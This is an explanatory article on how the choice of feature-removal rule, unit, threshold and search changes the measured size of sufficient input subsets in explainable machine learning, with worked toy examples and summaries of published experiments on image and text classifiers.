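# How the way features are removed changes the measured size of sufficient input subsets

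## How the size of a sufficient subset is measured

A sufficient input subset is a part of an input that is enough, by itself, for a machine-learning model to reach the same decision it reached on the whole input. For a photograph that a model labels "dog", the subset might be a patch of pixels around the muzzle, and for a review that a model scores as positive, it might be two or three words. Researchers use these subsets to explain single decisions of models whose internal workings are hard to understand. They generally want small subsets, which are easier for a person to inspect. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method and the name, and tested the method on neural networks for beer reviews, DNA sequences and handwritten digits.

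The measured size of a sufficient subset depends on the model, the input, and what the researcher substitutes for the pixels or words outside the subset.

### The condition, and the gap in it

A classifier is a function that takes an input x and returns a probability for each of a fixed list of classes. Write f_c(x) for the probability of class c. The input consists of features, the separate pieces that an explanation can keep or remove, such as pixels or words. A mask records which features stay and which go, without their values. The confidence threshold τ is the class probability that the kept features must still produce. A set of features S is then sufficient for class c when

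f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

where x_S is the input with the features in S at their original values and all the others removed. The explanation size is the number, or the share, of features in the smallest sufficient S that a search has found.

Neither x_S nor the inequality is defined until someone chooses a removal rule, a procedure that represents the absence of a feature. A classifier for colour images of 32 × 32 pixels computes its output from 3,072 numbers, three per pixel. It returns no output if some of them are missing, and no value of those numbers means "no pixel here". Carter and colleagues replace each removed feature with its average over the dataset. Recent work still takes much the same approach. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) defines its sufficient pixel sets using a masking value fixed in advance.

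Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, state the problem in general form. An ordinary model is a function of x alone, but an explanation by removal needs a function F(x, S) of the input and the subset. F should agree with the model when S contains every feature, and it should ignore the removed values, so that any two inputs that match on S give the same output. Many different functions meet both requirements for the same model, since every choice of overwriting value gives one, and the trained model does not determine which one to use. Covert and colleagues list 14 ways in which existing methods define F, from writing zeros to training a separate model for each subset. Some popular methods do not meet the second requirement, such as blurring a region, which leaves traces of the original values.

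### Four choices behind a reported size

A researcher makes four choices before measuring the size of a sufficient subset. One is the removal rule, and another is the unit, which might be a single pixel, a square patch, a superpixel (a cluster of neighbouring pixels with similar colour) or a word. Coarse units cannot be split, so a patch counts in full even if only one of its pixels is useful. Every set of patches is also a set of pixels, so with the same removal rule and threshold, the smallest sufficient set of pixels never covers more of the image than the smallest sufficient set of patches.

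The threshold can be an absolute probability, a fraction of the original confidence, or a requirement that the top class stay the same. When there are many classes, a subset can meet this last requirement with very low confidence. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, give the example of a photograph that a network classifies as a washbasin with confidence 0.6. A tiny set of pixels keeps "washbasin" as the top class, but with a confidence of only 0.04, so it would fail a threshold of one half. Raising τ never makes the smallest sufficient subset smaller, because any subset that meets a high threshold also meets a lower one.

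The remaining choice is the search, the procedure that proposes subsets to test. Published set-ups differ in all four choices. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied the original method to CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) uses beam search, which builds several candidate subsets in parallel.

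| Work | Unit | Removal rule | Threshold | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carter and colleagues, beer reviews | word | average word vector | score of 0.85 | backward selection |
| Carter and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | pixel | average over all images | probability of 0.99 | backward selection |
| *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* | superpixel | blur | 90% of the original score | beam search |
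| Kelly and Chockler | pixel | preset value, or another image | same top class, optionally with a minimum confidence | approximate causal search |

No two rows differ only in the removal rule, so the difference in size between two rows does not measure the effect of any single factor.

### Backward selection

The search that Carter and colleagues use works by elimination, and it goes like this:

1. Start with all the features in place.
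2. Remove each remaining feature on trial, one at a time, and run the model on what is left. Find the feature whose loss hurts the confidence least. Remove that one for good and put it on top of a stack.
3. Repeat step 2 until no features remain.
4. Begin again from the fully masked input. Take features off the stack, last removed first, and restore them until the confidence reaches τ.

Step 3 continues after the confidence first drops below τ because the confidence can recover as more features are removed. Carter and colleagues show this on a handwritten 9 with a threshold of 0.7. The full sweep leads to a clearly smaller set of pixels than stopping at the first drop. The network gives the 9 a probability of 0.704 on the smaller set and 0.700 on the larger one.

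The removal rule affects every step of this procedure, including the final check. The model's outputs on partly masked inputs determine which feature is removed next, so a different rule can change both the order of removal and the point at which the restored features suffice. Towards the end of the sweep, almost the whole input consists of replacement values.

Elimination is also slow, because with p features it takes p(p+1)/2 runs of the model. That is about 525,000 runs for a 32 × 32 pixel image and about 1.26 billion for a 224 × 224 one. For large photographs, the overinterpretation paper uses a shortcut that ranks pixels by gradients (the sensitivity of the output to small changes in each pixel) and removes them in batches. The shortcut still guarantees a sufficient subset, but the subset may be larger than the one the exhaustive procedure would find.

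Two reported subset sizes can differ by a factor of two because of the search alone, even when features are removed in the same way. Carter and colleagues tested the effect of the search on beer reviews, using a network that predicts a rating for aroma. They kept the model, the threshold and the mask for the final check the same, and varied only the order in which they restored the words. The order from backward selection gave subsets with a median length of 3.9% of the text, while the order from integrated gradients, a method that scores each feature by its importance to the decision, gave 7.7%. The largest subset was 17.3% of a review with backward selection and 89.7% with integrated gradients.

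### A subset with nothing to spare may not be the smallest

The word "minimal" has more than one meaning in this literature. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, call a sufficient set subset-minimal if no proper subset of it is sufficient, and cardinally minimal if no sufficient set has fewer features. The second property implies the first. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026), which looks for sufficient subsets of reasoning steps rather than pixels, proves a closely related fact. Removing any step from a smallest sufficient set makes it insufficient, because otherwise the remaining steps would form an even smaller sufficient set.

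A sufficient subset from which no word can be removed is not always the smallest one. Suppose the confidence threshold is 0.9 and a made-up review consists of the words "quite", "good" and "superb". The model's confidence is 0.97 with all three words, 0.95 with "quite good", 0.93 with "superb" and either other word, and 0.91 with "superb" alone. With only "quite" or only "good", it is at most 0.5. Backward selection removes "superb" first because that lowers the confidence least. It can then only end with "quite good", which needs both words to stay above the threshold, even though "superb" alone is sufficient.

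Carter and colleagues prove that removing any single feature from the subset backward selection returns would take the confidence below τ. The procedure returns the smallest sufficient set on its path of removals. The next removal on that path was the least harmful one available, and it took the confidence below τ, so any other single removal would have done so too. Removing two features at once might not, because confidence does not always rise with the amount of evidence. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that a network classifies as a ladybug, as it does the full photograph. When they add a few more pixels from the same photograph (10 according to one passage of the paper, 20 according to another), the network's answer becomes "adolescent newt". Bassan, Huang and Katz also prove that when random values replace the removed features, greedy deletion on a single input does not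 always end at a subset-minimal set.

Finding the smallest sufficient subset exactly is infeasible for large inputs. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) prove in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* that the problem is NP-complete for standard neural networks even with a fixed replacement value, and that even roughly approximating the smallest size is NP-hard in the worst case. The size found by a practical search is therefore an upper bound on the smallest size under the same removal rule. This complicates comparisons between rules a little, since a greedy search may come closer to the smallest size under one rule than under another.

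### One model, one input, three sizes

A model with four features makes it possible to set the search aside and watch the removal rule alone. Let its logit be

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3

A logit is a raw score that the model converts into a probability, with 0 corresponding to one half. The input is (2, 2, 2, 2), so the logit is 5, and the decision holds while the logit is positive. All four features have the same value and the same weight, so only the number of kept features matters and no search can miss the best subset. If k features stay and the other 4 − k take the replacement value b, the logit becomes 2k + (4 − k)b − 3. For three replacement values this gives:

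| Features kept | Logit with b = 0 | Logit with b = 1 | Logit with b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 1 | −7 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | −4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Explanation size** | **2** | **0** | **3** |

With replacement value 0, backward selection goes down the column from 5 to −3, then restores two features before the logit turns positive. With −1, it restores three because each removed feature now counts against the decision. With 1, it restores none because the fully masked input already gets the decision. Values above 1/3 and up to 3/4 give size 1, and values of −3 or lower make the whole input necessary.

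Authors differ on how to treat the size-0 case. Kelly and Chockler say that the explanation is then the empty set. Carter and colleagues return no subset at all, because they consider a decision that the model reaches even for the average input to be a kind of default, which is hard to attribute to anything in the particular input. Counting such inputs as zeros gives a lower mean size over a test set than leaving them out.

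Although a zero adds nothing to a sum, the measured size of 2 depends on where the feature scale puts zero. If we subtract 1 from every feature and call the results y₁ to y₄, the same model has the logit y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄ + 1, the same input becomes (1, 1, 1, 1), and writing zeros gives size 0 instead of 2. Shifts like this are routine in image processing. After the usual normalisation, as the overinterpretation paper notes, zero is the average pixel value, while in a raw image file it is black.

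The rule's effect on the measured size also depends on the other choices. If the decision requires a probability of 0.9 instead of one half, the logit must reach about 2.2, and the sizes for b = 0, 1 and −1 become 3, 2 and 4. If the four features come as two inseparable pairs, b = 0 still requires two features, but b = −1 now requires all four.

### Unfamiliar inputs, and the meaning of inflate and deflate

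The four-feature model is defined by a given formula, so its behaviour on any input is known. A neural network also has a definite output for any input of the right shape, but training shapes that output only for inputs similar to the training data. Inputs unlike the training data are called out-of-distribution, and most masked inputs are of this kind. On CIFAR-10, the average sufficient subset at a threshold of 0.99 covers less than 5% of the pixels, so the masked image is a few scattered dots on an even grey, unlike any photograph in the training set.

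A model's training data may not include even the standard symbol for missing data. For the DNA networks, Carter and colleagues replaced each removed base with a weight of 0.25 on each of the four nucleotides, the usual encoding for a base that the sequencing machine could not read. But they had filtered out every sequence with such a base, so the networks never trained on this encoding.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, call the resulting systematic distortion missingness bias. In their example, an image network correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out parts of the scan that are irrelevant to the diagnosis flips the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. A search that removed features this way would have to reject the visible region as a sufficient subset and try larger ones. For a scan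 that the network classifies as healthy, the same bias would make the measured subset smaller, because the black patches would themselves count as evidence for the decision and fewer real pixels would have to stay.

The four-feature model reproduces this reversal. For the opposite decision, which holds while the logit is negative, the input (0, 0, 0, 0) gives size 2 with replacement value 1 and size 0 with −1. For the positive decision, the same replacement values gave sizes 0 and 3, respectively. The value that gives the smaller explanation for one class therefore gives the larger one for the other, so a rule's error has no fixed direction that one could correct for.

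"Inflate" and "deflate" therefore describe one removal rule relative to another. A rule inflates a size if it makes it larger than a second, named rule does, with the model, input, unit, threshold and search all held fixed, and deflates it if it makes it smaller. On the input (2, 2, 2, 2), the replacement value −1 inflates the size relative to 0, and 1 deflates it; relative to 1, the value 0 inflates it. The second rule must be named because the model and input alone don't determine a size. Equal sizes don't show that two rules agree, because the thresholds may differ. For example, replacement value 0 with a threshold of one half gives size 2, and so does replacement value 1 with a threshold of 0.9.

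Covert and colleagues argue for averaging the model's output over the values that the removed features are likely to have, given the kept ones. They hold that only this rule is consistent with the axioms of probability, which could be a reason to make it the standard. If they are right, it is a good second rule to compare the others with, though the measured size would still depend on the choice of rule. The average is also hard to compute, and methods that use this rule in practice rely on approximations.

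## Replacing features with a fixed value: black, mean, blur and noise

Replacing each removed feature with a single value takes only one run of the model per mask, whereas averaging over the feature's likely values takes many. For images, the usual replacements are black, an average colour, a blurred copy of the picture, and noise.

### What each replacement writes and leaves

| Replacement | What goes into a removed pixel | What can survive | What it adds |
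|---|---|---|---|
| Black | the darkest value in each colour channel | dark parts of the image | dark areas with hard edges |
| Dataset mean | the average colour of all training images | parts close to that colour | grey areas with hard edges |
| Image mean | the average colour of the same image | the overall tint | flat areas, often with softer edges |
| Segment mean | the average colour of the segment around it | layout and coarse colour | flat patches |
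| Blur | a weighted average of the pixel and its neighbours | layout, colour and large shapes | out-of-focus areas |
| Replacing noise | a random value | nothing of that pixel | speckle |
| Added noise | the old value plus a random one | most of the picture, if the noise is weak | speckle |
| Shuffling | a pixel from elsewhere in the image | the image's colours, in their old proportions | fine texture |

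"Zero" has no row in this table because it means the mean colour in a normalised image but black in a raw image file. Normalisation converts a brightness v between 0 and 1 to (v − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for that colour channel. For ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, the usual red-channel constants are μ = 0.485 and σ = 0.229, so black (v = 0) becomes about −2.1.

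*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) sets features to zero after preprocessing and equates this with the dataset mean. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, also insert zero after preprocessing, and warn that it is not necessarily black. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, list zero and the dataset mean as two separate replacements. To know what colour a study used, readers need to know at which stage it inserted the zero and what the preprocessing subtracted.

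Replacing a pixel with a constant colour has no effect if the pixel already has that colour. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, studied this problem for integrated gradients, which multiplies each pixel's score by its difference from a baseline image. With a black baseline, black pixels get a score of zero even if they make up the object. In one of their examples, the method does not highlight the black parts of a killer whale. Sufficient subsets have a similar problem. If removed pixels are replaced with black, the whale's black back stays visible but is counted as removed. No smallest sufficient subset includes such a pixel, because keeping it changes nothing. Black therefore tends to make the measured size smaller for dark objects than a colour that would hide them.

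The problem also arises outside images. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a health model with blood sugar as one of its features. A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, so if zero is used to mean "missing", a model that has learned to link low levels with danger would predict a high risk.

Filling a segment of an image with its mean colour removes less information when the segment is smaller. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares filling each segment with its own mean colour to filling all segments with a single colour (white, black, red, green, blue or pink). The segment means hid less from the network than any single colour did, and the gap grew as the segments got smaller. In the limit, the mean of a one-pixel segment is the pixel's own colour, so replacing it changes nothing.

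Blur has a similar weakness. It hardly changes a clear sky, so a search that uses blur can count the sky as removed when it is still visible in the image. A narrow blur also leaves objects recognisable.

Noise can replace a pixel's value or be added to it, and the two are easy to confuse. Sturmfels and colleagues describe Gaussian noise centred on the original image and cut off at the valid pixel range. With a small spread, the photograph stays visible. As the spread grows, the result approaches uniform noise, which is unrelated to the photograph. A subset that suffices with one random draw may fail with the next.

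### Removing information while staying familiar

Picard and colleagues say a replacement should remove the information in the region it covers without making the image too different from the model's training images. If some information remains, the measured subset tends to be smaller than it would be under a rule that removed it, because the remaining information supports the decision but isn't counted. If the image becomes too different from the training images, the measured size can shift in either direction.

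Some of the unfamiliarity comes from the shape of the removed area rather than its colour. Constant colours and random values both tend to create sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, warn that masking pixels independently can act like an adversarial attack, in which slight changes to pixel values cause large swings in confidence. They draw small random masks and enlarge them smoothly so they have no sharp edges. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) removes pixels in a random order and concludes that a network's score falls partly because scattered pixels are isolated, as well as because the information in them is lost.

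Picard and colleagues measure how well a replacement meets each demand. For removal, they track how far the model's logits fall as they replace more of the image. For familiarity, they record the image's activations in the model's penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. They then measure the distance from those activations to the closest ones produced by a known image. A large distance means the model is processing something unlike its previous inputs, even if the image looks harmless to a person.

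### Insertion and deletion scores

Most of the experiments on fixed replacements concern attribution methods, which score every feature by its importance, and not sufficient subsets. Researchers commonly grade these methods with the insertion and deletion scores, which Petsiuk and colleagues established. Suppose a method ranks the d features of an input as u₁, u₂, …, u_d, the most important first. Then

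deletion = Σᵢ f(x with u₁, …, uᵢ replaced)

insertion = Σᵢ f(x with everything except u₁, …, uᵢ replaced)

where i runs from 1 to d. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly during deletion, which gives a low score, and rise quickly during insertion, which gives a high one.

The restoring phase of backward selection follows an insertion curve but stops as soon as the confidence reaches τ. The subset size is the number of features restored by that point, while the insertion score sums the whole curve. A new replacement value could halve every subset without changing the ranking of attribution methods, or change the ranking without changing the size of the smallest subset. Results about rankings are therefore weak evidence of how much a replacement changes subset sizes, though they do show how strongly the model's output depends on the replacement.

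Sturmfels and colleagues computed integrated gradients for 1,000 correctly classified photographs using several baselines, then removed the top-scoring pixels by blurring them or replacing them with the mean colour. Attributions that used a blurred baseline did especially well when the test also removed pixels by blurring. They warn that the test is hard to interpret, since the output may fall because the altered image is unnatural rather than because information was lost.

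In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) combined five replacements, four numbers of superpixels and two versions of ResNet50, a standard image network, into 40 set-ups for removing features from 100 ImageNet images. The replacements included the dataset mean, a colour from the same image, pieces of other photographs and two kinds of inpainting. Across the 40 set-ups, a handful of attribution methods were ranked in 17 different orders when the most important features were removed first, and in 23 when the least important were removed first.

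Blücher and colleagues compared the set-ups by removing superpixels in random order and measuring how much of the prediction survived on average. The choice of replacement affected this average more than the number of superpixels, their shape or the model did. The mean colour preserved less of the prediction when the superpixels were small, which fits the problem with scattered pixels. They also proposed a combined score, the insertion-type score minus the deletion-type score, which reduced the number of rankings to 7.

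### *Back to the Baseline*

Picard and colleagues tested more replacements and more attribution methods, using over 20,000 explanations in all. Their main model was a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, and they repeated the tests on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. For the ResNet50, they computed the deletion score of more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images.

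The 11 replacements were:

- zero, the dataset's mean colour, its median colour, and a random colour
- the image's own mean colour
- uniform noise and Gaussian noise
- pixels shuffled across the whole image, or only within a small area
- the image with either the magnitudes or the phases of its Fourier components scrambled

The Fourier components are waves of different widths that add up to the image. Magnitude is the strength of a wave and phase is its position, so scrambling the phases keeps the balance of fine and coarse detail but destroys the shapes. Blur was not among the 11.

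On the ResNet50, the deletion ranking changed greatly with the replacement, while the insertion ranking stayed fairly stable. On the vision transformer, the deletion ranking was just as unreliable, and the insertion ranking was also slightly unstable. The ranking from Blücher and colleagues' combined score still depended on the replacement in a test with 10 replacements and 12 attribution methods. Picard and colleagues suggest that this ranking had looked stable because earlier tests lacked replacements that remove a lot of information.

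#### Two propositions about linear models

The dependence appears even in a linear model. Picard and colleagues study f(x) = w·x + b, for which the best ranking can be worked out exactly. Replacing feature i with zero lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ. The first feature removed stays out for all d steps, so it lowers the deletion score d times, the second lowers it d − 1 times, and so on. Removing features in descending order of wᵢxᵢ therefore gives the lowest score. Their first proposition is that Gradient-Input (the gradient times the feature's value), integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion (the drop in output when one feature is removed) all produce this order for the linear model.

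In the second, removal adds noise drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The noise averages one half, so removing feature i changes the expected output by wᵢ/2, whatever xᵢ is. The best order therefore depends only on the weights. According to the proposition, the optimal methods are Saliency, which uses the gradient itself, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Both rank the largest weight first.

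The proposition has the sign reversed. Adding a positive amount to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so the lowest deletion score comes from removing the smallest weights first. A small example makes this easy to check. Take w = (3, 1), x = (1, 4) and b = 0, so that the output is 7. Gradient-Input gives the features 3 and 4 points and removes the second one first. Saliency gives them 3 and 1 and removes the first one first. The expected outputs after one and two removals add up as follows:

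| Removal rule | Gradient-Input order | Saliency order |
|---|---|---|
| Write zero | 3 + 0 = 3 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| Add noise from 0 to 1 | 7.5 + 9 = 16.5 | 8.5 + 9 = 17.5 |
| Add noise from −1 to 0 | 6.5 + 5 = 11.5 | 5.5 + 5 = 10.5 |

Lower scores are better, so Saliency loses with the noise that the proposition specifies and wins with noise of the opposite sign. The broader claim still holds after this correction, because the best method still changes with the removal rule. If the noise has a mean of zero, every order gets the same expected score, because such noise leaves a linear model's expected output unchanged. A search for sufficient subsets based on the expected output would then return the empty set for any input the model classifies confidently enough.

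#### Where the insertion score comes from

Picard and colleagues found an explanation for the stability of the insertion ranking when they measured how familiar the image was to the model at each step. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the model's usual range, so the ranking's stability is a weak reason to trust it. By contrast, 80% of the deletion score came from a small number of early steps, when the image was still close to normal.

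Insertion starts from an image that consists entirely of the replacement, which is unfamiliar to the model. It therefore favours whichever attribution method produces a familiar image in the fewest steps, and that may have little to do with why the model made its decision on the intact photograph. Sufficient subsets are also measured on unfamiliar images, since a subset that covers 5% of the pixels lies at the 5% point of an insertion curve, where 95% of the image is replacement.

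Picard and colleagues also tested eight replacements by giving the ResNet50 images made entirely of one replacement. For most of the eight, the model predicted particular classes with high confidence, though it should not favor any class if the replacement contains no information.

#### The trade-off and a replacement made for each model

None of the existing replacements both removed the information in the features and kept the image close to the model's training data. Those that lowered the logits most also moved the image furthest from that data, while those that kept it closer left more information in it. Picard and colleagues reject inpainting, where a generative model fills the gap, because the filling can bring the removed content back.

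They propose instead to build a replacement image for each model, independent of the image under study. The method starts with the average Fourier magnitudes of the dataset, which give the image a natural balance of coarse and fine detail. It then adjusts the phases to bring the activations in the penultimate layer as close to zero as possible. If all of them were zero, the last layer's output would depend only on its built-in constants. The images they generated for nine models look very different, and depend on the architecture, the training data and the data augmentation (random changes to the training images). This is evidence against the idea that some colour or texture is neutral for every network.

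The new replacement gave a better trade-off than the other 11, partly because of its design. The measure of removal is a fall in the logits, which zero activations largely guarantee. The measure of familiarity is a distance between activations, and for an image with zero activations that distance can't exceed the length of the smallest activation vector in the comparison set. Both guarantees apply to an image made entirely of the replacement, but a sufficient subset needs a mixture of photograph and replacement. The method also needs access to the model's internals, and the optimisation may not reach zero activations. Picard and colleagues did not measure the size of sufficient subsets, so it is unknown whether their replacement would make them larger or smaller than grey does.

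### When a fixed value deflates or inflates the size

In the four-feature model, replacing features with a value that supported the decision gave a smaller subset than replacing them with zero, and using a value that counted against the decision gave a larger one. This effect can become large in a model with many patches.

Divide an image into p patches and consider the margin between the predicted class and its only serious rival, which is the difference between their logits. Suppose that each kept patch adds g to the margin and each replaced patch adds a. With k patches kept, the margin is gk + a(p − k). If the threshold requires a margin of t, and g is larger than a, the smallest sufficient subset contains the smallest whole number of patches, zero or more, for which

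k ≥ (t − pa) / (g − a)

Let p = 100 and g = 0.2, and require a confidence of 0.9, which with two classes means a margin of about 2.2.

| Effect of one replaced patch (a) | Margin with every patch replaced | Patches that must stay |
|---|---|---|
| +0.03 | +3 | 0 |
| +0.01 | +1 | 7 |
| 0 | 0 | 11 |
| −0.02 | −2 | 20 |

In the last row, a replaced patch has only a tenth of the effect of a real one, yet the subset is almost twice as large as with a neutral replacement because so many patches are replaced. When a subset covers a tenth of the image, there are nine replaced patches for every real one, so even a faint preference for some class in each replaced patch adds up. Stray evidence in the replacement therefore affects sufficient subsets much more than it affects tests that remove only a few pixels.

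For any linear margin, if one replacement supports the class at least as much as another at every pixel, it can never give a larger sufficient subset, because any set that suffices under the less supportive replacement also suffices under the more supportive one. This applies to two flat colours only if the same colour is at least as supportive at every pixel. Replacements that use blur, noise or shuffled pixels often don't meet this condition.

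The model's output on an image made entirely of the replacement does not always predict whether the sufficient subset will be larger or smaller. Suppose that one replacement gives such an image a margin of −3, and that keeping the four patches adds 4, 2, 1 and 1 respectively. A second replacement gives a margin of −2, and each patch adds 1.75. Both margins reach 5 when all four patches are kept. The second replacement starts closer to the decision but needs two patches to make the margin positive, whereas the first needs only one. In a real network, the effect of replacing a patch also depends on its neighbours and on the edges between them.

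#### Measurements of size

Direct comparisons of subset size under different fixed values are much rarer than comparisons of rankings. *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) provides one. It uses ReX, a search program that covers parts of an image with a masking value, estimates how responsible each pixel is for the classification, and then restores pixels in that order until the class returns. For one network on photographs from ImageNet-1k V2, a newer test set for ImageNet, the average sizes were:

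| Masking value | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.23% | 6.17% | 2.25% |
| Average | 13.54% | 7.42% | 2.87% |
| Minimum | 22.09% | 12.73% | 4.95% |
| Maximum | 22.64% | 13.19% | 5.73% |

Replacing features with the maximum value instead of zero doubles the average subset size at the 0.9 threshold and multiplies it by about two and a half at threshold 0. The four values rank in the same order at all six thresholds. The choice of value matters about as much as a large change in the threshold, since the average colour at 0.9 gives roughly the same size as the maximum value at 0.5. Zero and the average colour give different sizes, so zero was not the average colour in this study.

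These figures fit two explanations, and we can't distinguish between them from the sizes alone. Values in the middle of the range may leave more of the photograph intact, since many pixels are already close to them. Alternatively, very dark or very bright areas may support rival classes, which the kept pixels then have to outweigh. ReX also uses the masking value when it ranks the pixels, so some of the gap may come from a worse ranking rather than from an increase in the size of the smallest sufficient subset.

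Replacing removed features with zeros does not always give small subsets. Bassan and colleagues trained self-explaining networks, which output their own sufficient subsets, on CIFAR-10. The subsets covered 50.8% of the input on average when the removed features were set to zero, and 12.99% when those features could take the worst values within a small range of the originals. Each rule had its own trained network, so the comparison is between whole training methods rather than two replacements on one model.

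In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) searched for small masks that preserve a vision transformer's output when the rest of the image is filled with a mixture of blurred and heavily distorted copies of it. They then tested the same masks with plain grey and plain blur as the fill. Over ten images, the average probability of the class was 0.68 on grey and 0.93 on blur. From grey to blur, the probability rose from 0.34 to 0.93 for a spaniel and from 0.26 to 1.00 for a coucal (a bird), but stayed at 0.97 for a carousel.

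With a threshold of 0.9, the spaniel and coucal masks would therefore be sufficient on blur but insufficient on grey, so a subset found with one replacement may not be sufficient with another. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the masks rely on the coarse context that blur leaves in place. The result doesn't prove that the smallest subset on grey is larger, because the search had tuned the masks to blur and a search on grey might have found different pixels.

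The choice of replacement can also change how many sufficient regions an image seems to have. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) counts the separate regions that are each enough for a ResNet-101's prediction, and tests white, black, random noise and the mean colour as replacements. With all four, accuracy was relatively low on images with only one or two such regions. Accuracy rose most consistently with the number of regions when the replacement was the mean colour. The experiment does not report the regions' sizes.

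The largest set of sizes comes from Kelly and colleagues, who ran ReX on 15 networks and 1,000 ImageNet images, always replacing removed pixels with zero after preprocessing. The average subset ranged from 5% of the image, for one of the ConvNeXt-V2 networks, to 25%, for an Inception network. They suggest that the very small subsets may indicate overfitting, but also that size reflects how well a network handles this kind of unfamiliar image, and that other masking values might affect the networks differently. Another reason to take the second explanation seriously is that the ConvNeXt-V2 and EVA networks, which had the smallest subsets on the whole, belong to families whose pretraining hides parts of each image, so they may be better adapted to missing regions. Because the study used only one replacement value, we can't tell how much of the fivefold range comes from the networks' use of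 evidence and how much from their response to the fill.

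## How the search for small subsets exploits unfamiliar inputs

A search for a small sufficient subset runs the model on many masked images and keeps the ones with the highest confidence. Most of these images are unlike the training data, so the model gives some of them high confidence by accident. A few random masks would rarely produce such an image, but a search that compares hundreds of thousands of masks tends to select one.

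### Why the best of many masks looks too good

A search can produce tiny subsets even when no input is unfamiliar. For example, suppose a linear model sorts images of 1,000 pixels into two classes. Each pixel adds either 0.1 or −0.1 to the margin between the classes, and a removed pixel adds nothing. If 530 pixels are positive and 470 are negative, the full image has a margin of 6, which gives a confidence of 0.998. A confidence threshold of 0.99 requires a margin of about 4.6, so 46 positive pixels, or 4.6% of the image, are enough.

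This model is more confident on 100 positive pixels, where its margin is 10, than on the whole image. On 46 random pixels, its average margin is about 0.3, which is close to chance. A second model with the same margin on the full image, but with its positive and negative pixels in unrelated places, would also average about 0.3 on the 46 pixels that the search chose for the first model. These results occur even with a perfectly neutral replacement value, because the search leaves out the counter-evidence.

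In a neural network, the effect of a pixel also depends on the pixels around it, so a pixel left alone on a grey background may push the output in a direction it never does inside the photograph. Suppose random masks that keep 5% of the pixels give normally distributed margins with a mean of 0, and the standard deviation is 1 under one removal rule and 2 under another. On average, the masks look equally uninformative under both rules, but about one in 460,000 reaches a margin of 4.6 under the first rule and about one in 93 does under the second. Over 525,000 runs, the number that backward selection needs for a CIFAR-10 image, that is roughly one sufficient mask under the first rule and 5,700 under the second.

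The second rule therefore gives a smaller measured size than the first, and a test on a few random masks would not reveal the difference. These figures are only an illustration, because the masks in a real search are related to each other. Backward selection can also do better than blind sampling, because each step builds on the favourable choices before it. It has many possible subsets to choose from, since there are about 6 × 10⁸⁶ ways to keep 51 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image.

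### Masks that work like adversarial attacks

Researchers ran into this problem early with soft masks, which can partly remove a pixel. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) optimises a single mask to lower a network's score for a class. It warns that the optimisation has a strong tendency to produce masks whose subtle structure triggers artefacts of the network, and argues that such masks do not represent natural changes to an image.

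*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) gives an example in which a network correctly recognises a photograph of a tabby cat with high confidence, but no longer recognises the cat after an optimised mask alters the photograph almost imperceptibly. Such a mask can also add a large amount of evidence, and this second effect matters more for sufficient subsets.

The usual remedies restrict the mask. The tabby cat paper suggests blurring pixels instead of overwriting them, penalising ragged masks, and enlarging small masks to the size of the image. Such restrictions only remove candidates from the search, so with everything else held fixed, they can never make the smallest sufficient subset smaller, though they can make it larger. They also add settings. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) points out that the model's response, the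 area of the mask and its smoothness have no common unit. A method that adds them into one objective will give a different mask for each choice of weights, with no clear way to compare the results.

Comparing masks is another way to check whether they reflect the features behind a decision. According to *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022), masks that reflect these features tend to resemble each other, while adversarial contributions differ from mask to mask, so averaging the masks partly removes them. If the individual masks are too irregular, however, their average looks like noise.

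A sufficient subset uses a hard mask, which either keeps a pixel exactly or replaces it completely, so the search can't add a faint pattern to the pixels it keeps. Carter and colleagues rely on this in their overinterpretation paper when they argue that adversarial examples add information to an image, whereas their subsets consist of unmodified pixels. But the network classifies the whole image, including the replaced pixels, which make up more than 97% of it for a typical CIFAR-10 subset.

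### Overinterpretation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Carter and colleagues say that a classifier overinterprets an image when it finds strong evidence for a class in regions that mean nothing to a person. They tested for this on CIFAR-10 with three convolutional networks, ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16. They used only test images that a network classified with at least 0.99 confidence, and the subset had to reach 0.99 too. Exhaustive backward selection took 30 to 60 seconds per image with the dataset mean as the replacement value.

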